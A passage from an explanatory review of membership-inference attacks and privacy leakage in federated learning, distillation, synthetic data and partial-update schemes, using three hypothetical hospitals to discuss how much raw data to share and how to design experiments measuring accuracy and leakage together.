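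The server can use the same procedure to test for membership. Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025), in *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, designed an attack, based on the likelihood-ratio attack, that works like this:

1. The server adds the record it wants to test to the public examples and receives the party's prediction for it.
2. It trains 32 imitation models on the party's predictions for random subsets of the public examples, without the tested record.
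3. It compares the party's confidence on the tested record with that of the imitations. The imitations behave much like the party's model but have never seen its records, so if the party is much more confident, the record is probably a member.

They attacked three versions of federated distillation. In FedMD, the parties first train on the public examples and then on their own records. DS-FL sharpens the combined predictions, and Cronus combines them in a way that limits the influence of outliers. The main experiments had ten parties with 40,000 CIFAR-10 photographs between them, and each party labelled 5,000 public photographs per round. The results below are the models' final accuracy and the share of members that the attack found in the first round at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

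| | Accuracy, little skew | Members found, little skew | Accuracy, strong skew | Members found, strong skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each party alone | 54.6% | not tested | 22.8% | not tested |
| FedMD | 76.6% | 10.4% | 60.6% | 2.1% |
| DS-FL | 71.3% | 19.4% | 45.0% | 3.7% |
| Cronus | 70.8% | 14.4% | 42.2% | 1.1% |

Skew between the parties weakened this attack but strengthened Zhu and colleagues' attack on model updates. Shi and colleagues explain that a model trained mostly on pictures of cats gives "cat" a high probability for nearly every picture. It is then confident about many non-members too, so they look like members. The dataset also matters. On pictures of clothing, the attack on DS-FL found at most 0.35% of members at the same false-positive rate.

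Shi and colleagues tested whether labelling more examples leaks more by varying the number of public photographs in DS-FL with moderate skew. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack found 29.3% of members with 5,000 photographs, 31.8% with 7,500 and 32.0% with 10,000. Doubling the number of photographs therefore added less than three points, nearly all of them between 5,000 and 7,500. Shi and colleagues think leakage rose because more public examples allow the server to train better imitations. They give one result per size, so we can't tell how much of the increase would remain if the models were retrained.

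A second version of the attack doesn't depend on the number of public examples. When the parties have similar class mixes, the server can use the other parties' models for comparison instead of training imitations, so it needs only each party's prediction for the tested record. With little skew, this attack on DS-FL found 22% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Labeling only a few examples therefore doesn't protect a party if one of them is the tested record, such as a patient's scan.

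The amount of local training had a larger effect. The attack found 8.1% of members when each party made two passes over its own records per round, 14.6% with four passes and 15.4% with six. Adding a little noise during training cut the share of members found from 15.8% to 2.9%, but it also lowered the models' average accuracy from 59.1% to 48.7%. The differential privacy parameter ε was above 10,000, so the noise gave no meaningful formal guarantee.

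Parties could also refuse to label any example that appears in their own training data. The server can work around this by training a model to imitate the party's other predictions and querying that model, or by asking for predictions on slightly altered copies of the record. In Shi and colleagues' tests, these workarounds found 4.5% and 4.2% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with about 20% to 22% when parties answered every query. But if South refuses only the scans it trained on, each refusal identifies a patient, much as selectively withholding records does, so South would also have to refuse many other scans at random.

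Predictions also reveal a party's class mix. The server can estimate it by averaging the party's predicted probabilities over public examples spread evenly across the classes, because classes that are common in the party's data get higher averages. For DS-FL with moderate skew, the largest error in any class's estimated share averaged about 0.1, half that of a random guess. In the lymph-node case, a server could use this to estimate how many of South's patients have cancer that has spread.

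### How distillation compares with sending updates

Shao and colleagues tested several methods under the same conditions, with ten parties whose class mixes were very uneven. The server acted as the attacker and was tested on 5,000 members and 5,000 non-members. FedPAQ is federated averaging with updates rounded to 4 bits per number, and FedED is a form of distillation that trains an extra model at the server.

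| Method | Model accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 66.8% | 65.5% |
| Federated averaging, noise during training | 61.2% | 52.1% |
| Federated averaging, random cropping of images | 73.2% | 53.5% |
| FedPAQ | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| FedMD | 47.5% | 51.8% |
| FedED | 43.4% | 50.8% |

Parties that send less information leak less here, but their models are also less accurate. FedMD was 19 points less accurate than federated averaging. Adding a little noise to federated averaging protected privacy almost as well and reduced accuracy by less than a third as much. Random cropping, which trains the model on a different part of each image every time, improved both accuracy and privacy. Parties should therefore try methods that reduce overfitting before they share less information.

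The low scores for distillation also depend on the attack. FedMD's 51.8% is close to guessing, but Shi and colleagues' attack on FedMD was 59% to 70% accurate on CIFAR-10, depending on the skew. The experiments used different networks and public data, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) finds that defences based on distillation typically reduce attack accuracy to about 50–55% and change model accuracy only slightly. The pinpoint attack, which flags a tenth of the members and nobody else, also scores 55%, so that range doesn't rule out serious leakage for some people.

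The number of rounds also matters because the server can keep every prediction it receives. A party that labels 5,000 examples in each of ten rounds sends 50,000 predictions. *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning* (2026) describes an attack, AdaMSA, that uses predictions from earlier rounds to perform better.

### Adding synthetic records

Generated records can make up for a poor class mix, much as a shared pool does. In FedGC (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2023, *Federated Learning Empowered by Generative Content*), each party uses a public image generator to make pictures of every class and adds them to its own training data. The pictures stay with the party that made them, so the parties share only the usual model updates. The variable is the total number of generated pictures.

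On CIFAR-10 with ten parties and strong skew, federated averaging reached 61.3% accuracy without generated images, 67.1% with 500, 74.5% with 10,000 and 76.9% with 20,000. Accuracy was 76.4% with 50,000, so the gain had levelled off, as it does with real shared records.

In the membership test, the attacker has the joint model and a few records whose membership it knows, and trains a classifier on the model's loss. Ye and colleagues compared models trained to similar accuracy.

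| Generated pictures | 50,000 real pictures: model accuracy | 50,000 real pictures: attack accuracy | 10,000 real pictures: model accuracy | 10,000 real pictures: attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.7% | 60.6% | 35.5% | 77.6% |
| 10,000 | 61.7% | 52.1% | 36.0% | 52.8% |
| 20,000 | 62.5% | 51.2% | 39.2% | 52.9% |
| 50,000 | 62.5% | 51.6% | 38.7% | 52.4% |

Leakage fell sharply with the first 10,000 generated pictures and hardly changed after that. Ye and colleagues didn't test fewer than 10,000 in this experiment, so the results don't show whether fewer would be enough.

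Much of the drop in leakage may come from shorter training. Ye and colleagues point out that generated pictures speed up training, so the model reaches the same accuracy after fewer steps on the real ones, and a model that has trained less on a record usually leaks less about it. They also suggest that the generated pictures dilute the real ones, but this is probably not the main reason. Adding 10,000 pictures to 50,000 lowers the weight of each real picture by only a sixth, while the attack's lead over guessing shrank by about four fifths. The attack is simple and uses only the loss, so a server that sees each party's updates could probably find more members.

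The hospitals' other problem is that public image generators may not be able to produce realistic pancreatic CT scans. Ye and colleagues tested their method on pictures of skin lesions, which their generator could not draw properly. Images generated from text descriptions still improved the joint model. Images made by altering real patients' photographs did not help on their own, but a mixture of both kinds worked best. Sharing the altered images carries a greater privacy risk, because each one is based on a real patient's photograph.

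There is less evidence on sharing synthetic records. Shao and colleagues tested two approaches, one that condenses a party's data into a small set of artificial examples and one that blends pairs of real records. In their overall comparison, the best method of this kind was less accurate than the models the parties trained alone. They knew of no attack that uses only the shared synthetic data, so they assumed the attacker would guess at random and did not measure membership leakage from synthetic records.

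### Sending only part of each update

In 2015, Shokri and Shmatikov proposed an early form of collaborative learning in which the parties share only part of what they learn. According to Mazzone, Everts and colleagues (2024) in *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes*, each party trains its own model, downloads some of the joint model's parameters, and uploads some of its gradients. The parties don't wait for one another, so there are no common rounds.

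Melis and colleagues tested whether sharing only part of the gradients reduces leakage. Two parties trained a model on student essays and reviews to classify texts as positive or negative. One party tried to infer a property of the other's texts from its updates, such as whether the writers in a batch came from Antwerp. The table shows the AUROC of these attacks for different fractions of gradients shared.

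| Property | 10% of gradients | 50% of gradients | 100% of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's region | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Author's gender | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Whether the text is truthful | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Sharing fewer gradients reduced leakage only slightly. With a tenth of the gradients, the attacker could still infer all three properties most of the time, probably because each property affects many gradients and a small fraction of them is enough to detect it. These attacks infer properties of a batch, not membership, so they don't show how well a membership attack would do with fewer gradients.

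Melis and colleagues also tested how batch size affects membership inference. In their text and location models, each word or place has its own parameters, which change only when it appears in a batch. The updates therefore reveal which places a batch contains, and the attacker checks whether these include all the places in a person's profile. With larger batches, more profiles match by chance. On location data, the attack's precision fell from 0.99 with 100 records per batch to 0.62 with 2,000.

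The second quantity was the number of places the model could use. Cutting it from 30,000 to 3,000 lowered the attack's precision from 0.91 to 0.65 and the model's AUROC from 0.64 to 0.51, about the same as guessing. With the essays and reviews, cutting the vocabulary from 4,000 words to 500 lowered the attack's precision from 0.94 to 0.82 and the model's AUROC from 0.91 to 0.84. In both cases, sharing less reduced leakage but also made the model worse.

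### Which layers matter

Mazzone and colleagues tested which layers of a model leak the most, assuming that the attacker sees only some of them. They ran a membership attack on each layer separately. On Purchase100, the attack was 55.1% accurate on the output of the second-to-last layer and 90.1% accurate on that of the last layer. On handwritten digits, the figures were 50.8% and 64.5%. Seeing several layers gave the attacker little advantage over seeing only the last of them. They explain that early layers learn general patterns that apply to any record, while later layers are more likely to memorise specific training examples.

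The share of an update that a party sends can be a poor predictor of how much membership information leaks. Mazzone and colleagues tested a defence that encrypts some layers during training, so that nobody sees their parameters or gradients. Three parties trained a small network on 30 handwritten digits each, and the attacker controlled two of them. Encrypting only the last layer reduced attack accuracy from 73.2% to 54.2% and left test accuracy unchanged at 48.7%. The last layer contains about 210 of the network's 24,400 parameters, so hiding less than 1% of the model removed about four fifths of the attack's advantage over random guessing.

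Mazzone and colleagues deliberately used little training data to make the models vulnerable. With only 90 training images, a balanced test can include at most 180 records, which gives a standard error of nearly four points. The 19-point drop is too large to be noise, but the remaining 4 points could be noise.

Other ways of sending a small part of the model don't necessarily protect members. In parameter-efficient federated learning, the parties adapt a large model by training only a small number of parameters. *Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization* (2026) reports attack accuracies of up to 61% in this setting without differential privacy.

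Encrypting the last layer also doesn't protect the predictions, so anyone who receives them can still run an attack that needs only the model's output. It makes training much slower too. The small digit network took about a minute to train without encryption, 727 hours with the last layer encrypted and 2,233 hours with everything encrypted. Mazzone and colleagues describe their software as a prototype with much room for improvement. They also suggest encrypting layers only once they start to leak, which for the digit network was after about 90 passes over the data.

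## Measuring accuracy and leakage in the same experiment

To choose f, a hospital needs to know how each extra batch of shared records changes both accuracy and membership leakage. Most experiments measure only one. The table below lists the main experiments that varied how much the parties share, along with two that measured both accuracy and leakage in other settings. *De-identification is not enough* (2024) covers a model trained on clinical notes in one place. *Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks for Privacy Measurement in Federated Learning* (Duong, Gomez-Krämer and colleagues, 2026) compares eight ways of training on aerial photographs.

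| Study | What varied | Accuracy | Membership leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Pool size β and distributed portion α | Yes | No |
| Huang and colleagues | β from 1% to 3%, α from 10% to 30% | Yes | No |
| Jazi and Ben-Gal | f of 0%, 20%, 40% and 100% | Yes | No |
| Yoshida and colleagues | Share of phones that upload images | Yes | No |
| Malpetti and colleagues | Public data added to private cohorts | Only against pooled training | Yes |
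| Lu and colleagues | Coreset size | Yes | Yes |
| Ye and colleagues | Number of generated pictures | Yes | Yes |
| *United We Defend* | Share of classes a party trains on per round | Yes | Yes |
| *FedPix* | Size of the images that clients upload | Yes | Yes |
| *De-identification is not enough* | Number and length of training notes | Yes | Yes |
| Duong and colleagues | Separate, federated or pooled training | Yes | Yes |

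None of the four studies that varied the amount of raw data shared included a membership attack. No published study, including those from 2025 and 2026, seems to have varied f and reported both accuracy and leakage.

The closest experiment is in *FedPix*, from October 2026. Each of ten clients runs its images through a small network that shrinks and distorts them, then uploads the results with their labels for the server to train the classifier on. *FedPix* tested 12 upload sizes on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are 32 pixels wide. Classifier accuracy rose from 37.1% with images 4 pixels wide to 65.1% with images 24 pixels wide, while attack accuracy stayed between 49% and 58% at all sizes. But every client uploads a version of every record, so the experiment varies how much detail each record keeps, not how many records leave the client. The attack is also the older kind from Shokri and colleagues,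 scored by its average accuracy.

In the clinical notes study, the model assigns diagnosis codes to notes. With notes of up to 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words), cutting the training set from 8,066 notes to 6,050 lowered the attacker's membership advantage from 0.43 to 0.36. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.71 to 0.70. Under dilution, leakage should have risen, because each note counts for more in a smaller training set.

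### How the likelihood-ratio attack works

Many recent audits use the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced. Suppose an outsider has Anna's scan and diagnosis and can query the hospitals' lymph-node model. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker collects scans that resemble the hospitals' data and trains many imitation models, known as shadow models, on random samples of them. About half of the samples include Anna's scan.
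2. The attacker queries every shadow model with Anna's scan, notes the probability p that it gives the correct answer, and converts it to the score log(p/(1 − p)). These scores roughly follow a normal distribution.
3. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the scores from models that trained on Anna's scan, and another to the scores from models that didn't.
4. The attacker queries the hospitals' model with the scan and divides the likelihood of its score under the "with Anna" distribution by the likelihood under the "without Anna" one. A high ratio points to membership.

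Suppose the shadow models' scores on Anna's scan average 4 when they trained on it and 2 when they didn't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the hospitals' model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, its score is 4.6, which is 24 times as likely if Anna's scan was in the training data as if it wasn't. Ben's scan is so typical that the averages are 4.6 with it and 4.5 without it, so the same score is about equally likely either way. The loss-threshold attack treats both patients the same, because the loss is 0.01 for each.

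The ratio is the right choice because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test on the same score catches more members at a given false-positive rate if the two distributions are correct. Carlini and colleagues report that LiRA succeeded ten times as often as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates. An "offline" version takes less compute because it trains only shadow models without the record, then checks how unusual the real model's score would be among theirs. Zhu and colleagues' FedMIA applies similar reasoning to federated learning, using the other clients' updates in place of shadow models.

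### Why average attack accuracy hides the patients at most risk

The distance between the two distributions differs from patient to patient. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker identifies a patient about 14% of the time if the distributions are two standard deviations apart, and about 97% of the time if they are five apart. Suppose the distributions are five standard deviations apart for 12 of South's 600 patients and identical for the rest. The average attack accuracy is then only 51%, although the attacker can identify nearly all of those 12 patients.

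*On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a real example from *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024). At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate was 99.9% for a single record, while the average over all records was 4%.

*Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (2026), by Knolle, Menten and colleagues, also reports near-perfect attacks on individual patients, even where attacks overall did little better than guessing. The number of highly exposed patients grew with the size of the model. Groups underrepresented by disease status, self-reported race, insurance, sex or imaging protocol faced disproportionately high risk. Sharing records could therefore help or harm a small group of South's patients without changing South's average much.

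### Accuracy and leakage on aerial photographs

Duong and colleagues used two public collections, UC Merced (2,100 photographs in 21 classes) and AID (10,000 in 30 classes). They set aside 30% of each to measure accuracy and split the rest at random into members and non-members 32 times. For each split, they trained on the members with eight methods, for a total of 512 training runs. For LiRA, they attacked each model using the 31 models from the other splits as shadow models, so the attack needed no extra training.

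In pooled training, one model trained on all the members. In the other methods, 10 clients (UC Merced) or 20 clients (AID) each held an equal share of the members. Depending on the method, the clients trained separately, used federated averaging or FedProx, or exchanged features, which are the internal descriptions a network computes for an image. FedFT shares only the average features for each class, while FedFFT and FedMFT share both features and model parameters. The table leaves out two methods that use FedProx because their results were close to those of their counterparts. The true-positive rates are measured at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

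| Method | UC Merced: accuracy | LiRA AUROC | True-positive rate | AID: accuracy | LiRA AUROC | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 97.1% | 0.785 | 8.7% | 93.4% | 0.689 | 7.1% |
| FedMFT | 93.8% | 0.649 | 6.6% | 86.0% | 0.611 | 6.2% |
| FedFFT | 92.5% | 0.626 | 6.5% | 87.2% | 0.597 | 6.3% |
| FedFT | 90.3% | 0.653 | 6.5% | 74.6% | 0.580 | 5.9% |
| Federated averaging | 87.3% | 0.695 | 7.6% | 84.4% | 0.600 | 6.3% |
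| Separate | 79.1% | 0.565 | 5.7% | 71.2% | 0.542 | 5.3% |

Pooled training gave the most accurate models and leaked the most, while separate training gave the least accurate models and leaked the least. Between those extremes, higher accuracy didn't always come with more leakage. On UC Merced, FedFFT was five points more accurate than federated averaging and leaked less. On AID, it was three points more accurate and leaked about the same. Duong and colleagues write that privacy decreases as accuracy increases, but their results only partly support this.

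The differences in the true-positive rates are hard to interpret. If half of the training photographs were members, each UC Merced model had about 735 non-members, and 0.1% of those is less than one photograph. Each photograph was also a member in only about 15 shadow models, which is few for estimating a separate variance per record. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) reports that a single variance for all records is more stable with few shadow models, and that separate variances work better from about 64 shadow models.

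The pooled model leaked most, which is surprising because it trained on ten or twenty times as many photographs as a separate model. This may be partly because it trained for more steps. With half the photographs as members and batches of 16, a separate UC Merced client took about five steps per pass over its data, while the pooled model took about 46.

Gupta, Stripelis and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Deep Regression Models for Neuroimaging*, found a similar ordering for models that estimate a person's age from a brain scan. Their best attacks were 78% and 83% accurate on two kinds of centrally trained model, while successful attacks on federated models averaged 58% to 64%. They argue that federated training reduces overfitting, but that it is slow and vulnerability grows with every round. The two attackers had different information, since the one attacking the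 central models knew 1,500 of the training scans.

Jälkö and colleagues describe a bias that also makes pooled models look worse. Shadow models that draw their training data from one fixed collection overlap, so they vary less than models trained on independent samples. The two distributions then look too narrow, and too easy to tell apart. The variance shrinks by a factor of about

1 − N/N₊

where N is the size of each training set and N₊ the size of the collection. If half the photographs were members, this factor was 0.5 for the pooled and federated models but 0.95 for separate clients on UC Merced. Under Jälkö and colleagues' formula for normal distributions, correcting the variances would lower the AUROC from 0.785 to about 0.71 for pooled training and from 0.695 to about 0.64 for federated averaging. The separate models would stay at about 0.56. The order doesn't change, but about a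 third of the pooled model's lead over the separate ones disappears. This simple correction can overshoot, because some of the variation comes from the randomness of training and not from the choice of records.

### An experiment that varies f

Duong and colleagues compared only two cases, sharing no photographs and sharing all of them. A study for North, East and South could use much the same method but add intermediate fractions. Accuracy rises fastest at low f, so the tested values should be closest together there, for example 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%. Each hospital should also train alone, because joining the group without sharing any records may give a small hospital most of the benefit.

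If South sends East 300 records, East's training set grows from 900 to 1,200. Any change in the results could then come from a better mix of patients, more data or more training steps. The researchers should run one version in which East's training set grows and another in which it stays at 1,200, with East adding new patients of its own when South sends fewer. Jazi and Ben-Gal did something similar for accuracy. The researchers should use the same number of training steps at every f in both versions and report the two sets of results separately.

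At f = 50%, the records fall into three groups: the 300 South shares, the 300 it keeps, and the 2,400 held by North and East. The experiment should measure leakage separately for each group, because sharing can raise the risk for one group and lower it for another, and the average over all 3,000 patients could then stay the same.

The experiment should score leakage separately for each observer. For East, the researchers should count all 300 shared records as exposed and attack only the ones South kept. North, the server and an outsider each need their own attack on all three groups, using only the information that observer would have. Bai and colleagues point out that when a few organisations train together, one of them can act as the server. The experiment should therefore also test the case where East is both a participant and the server, because East would then see South's updates as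 well as its shared records.

The researchers should repeat the experiment over many random splits, each time choosing which patients are members and then which of its members South shares. They should assign whole patients rather than single scans. Knolle and colleagues note that patients often contribute several similar records, and having one patient's scans among both members and non-members would make the two harder to tell apart. With 64 splits and eight fractions, the study would need 512 federated training runs, as many as Duong and colleagues ran in total.

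More splits also show which patients are consistently at risk. Jebreel and Sánchez ran LiRA repeatedly and found that, at extremely low false-positive rates, it flagged very different records from run to run. Rankings of the records by likelihood ratio were more stable. A single run is therefore better for estimating how many patients are exposed than for identifying them.

The researchers could save computing by measuring the loss ratio at many values of f and running the full attack at only a few. The loss ratio is the model's average loss on new records divided by its average loss on training records, so computing it requires no attack. Jebreel and Sánchez found that it closely tracked LiRA's success. For an image classifier with 99.9% accuracy on training data and 93.6% on new data, the ratio was 71, so the overfitting was much clearer in the loss than in the accuracy.

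Each run has only 300 non-members from South's patients, too few to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Pooling the 64 splits gives 19,200 scores, with about 19 false positives at that rate. The same patients recur across splits, so the scores aren't independent, but they are enough for a rough estimate.

Another problem is that if the researchers combine scores from different patients and set one threshold for everybody, the average false-positive rate may be 0.1% while a tenth of the patients have a rate of 1% and the others zero. Jälkö and colleagues solve this by standardizing each record's scores before combining them. They subtract the average score of the models that didn't train on the record and divide by the standard deviation of those models' scores. With 64 shadow models, this gave a true-positive rate close to the average they had calculated record by record with 4,096 models,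 while combining the raw scores gave a rate that was too high.

The attacker also has to choose a threshold without knowing which candidates are members. Jebreel and Sánchez tested this on CIFAR-10 with a model trained to avoid overfitting. They used shadow models to set the threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.001%, but the actual rate averaged 0.033%. The share of flagged candidates who were truly members would be 91% if 10% of all candidates were members, and 67% if only 1% were.

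### What could distort the results

**Overlap between the attacker's data and the pool.** Attackers train shadow models on their own data, some of which may be in the shared pool. If the attacker uses pooled records as known non-members, the attack trains on wrong labels, because the joint model was trained on those records. If the same records also appear in the test set, the attack repeats labels from its training. The researchers should keep the test records separate from the attacker's data and state whether that data includes the pool.

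East would realistically have access to the pool, so its attack should use South's shared records. An outsider doesn't have them. If the researchers gave the outsider the pool anyway, the outsider's data would grow with f, and its attack would improve even if the model leaked no more.

An attack can appear to detect members when it is only recognising which hospital their data came from. Suppose the members in a test come from South and the non-members from North. An attack that recognises South's scanner will separate them perfectly, even if the model never trained on South's patients. This false signal may fade as sharing makes the hospitals' training data more alike, which would look like a fall in leakage. Each hospital's non-members must therefore come from its own patients. As a check, the researchers can run the same attack on a model trained without any of South's data. If the attack's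 accuracy is clearly above 50%, it is detecting something other than membership.

Differences between hospitals can also make an attack fail. In Gupta and colleagues' study, eight parties each attacked the other seven, for a total of 56 attacks. With the 3D network, all 56 did better than guessing when the parties had people of similar ages, with an average accuracy of 60.1%. When ages differed between parties, only 28 did, but the average was 61.0% because it left out attacks at or below 50%. When both ages and the amount of data differed, 25 attacks succeeded, and accuracy reached 80% for some pairs of parties. An average over the successful attacks leaves out the failures and doesn't show how exposed the most vulnerable parties are.

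Published results on skew also conflict. *The effect of data imbalances on membership inference attacks in federated learning* (van Dartel, 2024) found significantly higher attack accuracy when the data was balanced. Shi and colleagues' attack on predictions showed the same pattern, but FedMIA showed the opposite. The effect seems to depend on what the attacker sees, so a fall in leakage to one observer is weak evidence of a fall in leakage to others.

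Training often stops early, when accuracy is no longer improving. *FedPix* stops once a round adds less than 1% to accuracy, so models for different upload sizes may have trained for different numbers of rounds. Sharing records usually speeds up learning, so a rule like this would stop training sooner at high f, leaving the model less time to memorise the kept records. Hospitals would benefit from this if they also stopped early, but it is a different effect from dilution. Researchers can separate the two effects by reporting leakage both after a fixed number of steps and at a fixed accuracy.

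Low measured leakage may only mean that the attack was weak. On UC Merced, two attacks based on the model's confidence identified 0.0% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate for all eight methods, while LiRA identified 5.7% to 8.7% in the same models. With only the two weaker attacks, the experiment would have shown no difference in leakage between sharing everything and sharing nothing.

How well LiRA works depends on how the hospitals train their models. Jebreel and Sánchez compared three training recipes on CIFAR-10. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, LiRA identified 10.3% of members with the standard recipe, 2.7% with extra measures against overfitting, and 0.5% when the researchers also started from a model pretrained on other images. Test accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.1% and then 97.0%. Researchers who study f with a poor recipe could therefore attribute to sharing a reduction in leakage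 that better training would achieve without it.

The best version of the attack changed too. Using a separate variance for each record found more members with the standard recipe, while using a single variance found more with the two better recipes. Niu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) benchmarked 15 attacks in a paper also titled *SoK* and showed that rankings can change with the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the attack from Shokri and colleagues had a membership advantage of 34.5%, against 32.8% for guessing "member" whenever the model is right. On CIFAR-100, the simple guessing attack had the higher advantage, 70.6% against 58.5%. Changing f also changes the training data, so the researchers should run several attacks at each fraction and report the strongest.

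## How parties choose the fraction to share

In practice, parties choose the fraction f without measuring both accuracy and leakage at each value. Some take a percentage from an accuracy curve. Others use a fraction determined by consent or contracts, negotiate one with their partners, or train first and then test for leakage.

### Percentages taken from accuracy curves

Zhao and colleagues' experiments led to the practice of building a shared pool of 5% to 10% of all data. Jazi and Ben-Gal recommend sending 20% to 40% of a party's records to each trusted peer, and Yoshida and colleagues assume uploads from fewer than 1% of users. A party can adopt any of these figures without knowing anything about its own data, but they are percentages of different things, so they expose very different numbers of people among the 3,000 patients of North, East and South.

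| Rule | Patients whose records leave their hospital |
|---|---|
| Pool of 10% of all records | 300 |
| 20% to each of the two other hospitals, same sample for both | 600 |
| 20% to each of the two others, fresh sample for each | 1,080 |
| 40% to each of the two others, fresh sample for each | 1,920 |
| Uploads from under 1% of patients | fewer than 30 |

The pool and peer-to-peer percentages mark the point where accuracy stops improving much. Each extra record adds less accuracy than the one before but exposes one more patient, so a party that gives any weight to exposure should stop before that point. The percentages therefore work better as upper limits than as targets. They also come from experiments with data far more skewed than most hospitals have.

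Yoshida and colleagues base their 1% on an assumption about how many people will agree to upload data, not on an accuracy curve. They add that larger incentives would persuade more people. The operator's budget therefore sets the fraction in that arrangement.

### Letting trust, consent or law decide

Jazi and Ben-Gal did not test their scheme against any attack. They rely instead on restricting the exchange to peers who trust each other, such as small research collaborations or company departments with confidentiality agreements. They also point out that such peers may already hold some of each other's data through shared folders or group chats. The same can be true of hospitals. If South has transferred 60 patients and their scans to East, its f towards East is already 10%.

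Parties decide who may receive their records based on trust, but trust doesn't determine how many records to share. A recipient can also become less trustworthy after a change of management or a data breach, and it will still have copies of the records.

The fraction f can't exceed the share of patients who consent. If 30% of South's patients consent, South can share at most 180 records, but it still has to decide how many of those to share.

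Legal restrictions often lead parties to share no data (f = 0). Malpetti and colleagues note that legal protections for biomedical data are fragmented and full of exceptions, so many institutions adopt conservative policies even for data that don't identify anybody on their own. A hospital can therefore choose f = 0 without estimating any risk.

Parties that share only their less sensitive data need to know what an outsider could link it to. For example, Malpetti and colleagues cite work that inferred people's genetic variants from their gene expression, which is generally considered less sensitive than a genome because it changes with tissue and disease and contains no stable identifying variants. Somebody who already had a person's DNA sequence could use those inferred variants to tell with high certainty whether that person had taken part in a study.

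### The collaborative learning game

Pejó and colleagues treat the choice as a game between two companies that train a model together. Neither hands over records, so f = 0 throughout. Each company n chooses how strongly to protect its own data, on a scale from p = 0 (no protection) to p = 1 (complete protection, which amounts to training alone). Its utility is

u_n = B_n · b(θ_n, Φ_n(p₁, p₂)) − C_n · c(p_n)

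θ_n is the company's prediction error when it trains alone, and Φ_n is its error when both parties train together. The benefit b is the reduction in error, or zero if the joint model is no better. The privacy loss c falls from 1 at p = 0 to 0 at p = 1. B_n and C_n are the weights the company gives to accuracy and privacy. In the experiments, b is the reduction as a share of θ_n, and c is 1 − p.

An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither company wants to change on its own. Training alone is always one. If the partner withholds everything, a company that contributes gains no accuracy and still pays in privacy. To measure how much accuracy is lost at any other equilibrium, Pejó and colleagues define the price of privacy:

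price of privacy = 1 − (total benefit at the equilibrium)/(total benefit with no protection)

A price of 0 means the companies get the full gain from collaborating, and a price of 1 means they lose all of it.

The experiments by Pejó and colleagues involve two companies that recommend films. The researchers took 998,539 MovieLens ratings by 6,040 users and about 10 million Netflix ratings by 46,462 users, and divided the users between the companies. The companies took turns training the same model and shared only the part that describes films. The company with fewer users gained more. Protection hurt the company that used it more than it hurt the partner.

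**Withholding ratings.** Pejó and colleagues first let one company withhold ratings while the other used everything. With MovieLens split equally, the benefit of full collaboration was 0.990, which is probably a percentage, meaning that training together reduced the error by about 1%. If so, the ratio C/B is the percentage error reduction a company would require to expose all its data. A company contributes everything if its C/B is 0.990 or less and trains alone if it is higher, so no company withholds only part of its data.

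This is because withholding ratings quickly reduces the benefit. Withholding a tenth of them reduces the benefit of 0.990 by at least 0.14 and lowers the privacy loss by a tenth of C/B, so it is worthwhile only if C/B is above 1.4. But a company with a ratio that high has already left the collaboration, because its privacy loss from full collaboration exceeds 0.990. The benefit falls this fast because a company tests the joint model on its own users. Once it has withheld about 70% of its ratings, the joint model predicts its users' ratings no better than its own model does.

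This result doesn't carry over directly to handing over records. A hospital that hands over nothing can still take part in federated training, so it starts from the federated model's accuracy, not a loss. The first records it hands over may then add the most accuracy. If they do, and each record adds the same privacy risk, the hospital's best choice can easily be to hand over some of its records but not all.

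The companies could instead add random noise to each rating, with a differential privacy parameter ε. Pejó and colleagues convert ε to the protection scale with p = 1/(ε + 1), so ε = 4 is p = 0.2. At this level, the benefit falls by only about 0.07 while the assumed privacy loss falls by 20%, so moderate noise is sometimes the best choice. If the partner uses no protection, a company adds no noise when C/B is below 0.349, chooses ε = 4 between 0.349 and 1.150, and trains alone above 1.150. At ε = 4, the price of privacy is 0.066, so the two companies lose 6.6% of the achievable gain.

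When both companies care about privacy and have ratios between 0.4 and 0.9, both choose ε = 4 and the price of privacy rises to 0.131. If either ratio is 1 or more, they don't collaborate. This cutoff is lower than the 1.150 in the one-sided case, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Pejó and colleagues found these equilibria by letting the companies respond to each other in turn, starting with no protection. Starting with more protection led the companies to train alone more often.

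### Estimating the gain before sharing anything

To play this game, each company has to know how accurate the joint model will be, which it can't measure without the partner's data. Pejó and colleagues suggest that each company simulate the collaboration with its own data, which they call self-division:

1. The companies tell each other how large their datasets are.
2. Each company splits its own users into two groups with the same size ratio.
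3. It trains on one group alone, then on both together, at several levels of protection.
4. It calculates the equilibrium from these results, and the companies collaborate if both expect a positive utility.

If South were considering East, it would split its 600 patients into groups of 240 and 360.

Pejó and colleagues tested the method on Netflix ratings with B = 1 and C = 0.1. Both companies concluded that they should use no protection, but the equilibrium calculated from the full data was ε = 4 for both, with a price of privacy of 0.25. The mistake helped them, because their utilities were 0.21 and 0.07 without protection, compared with 0.14 and 0.06 at the true equilibrium.

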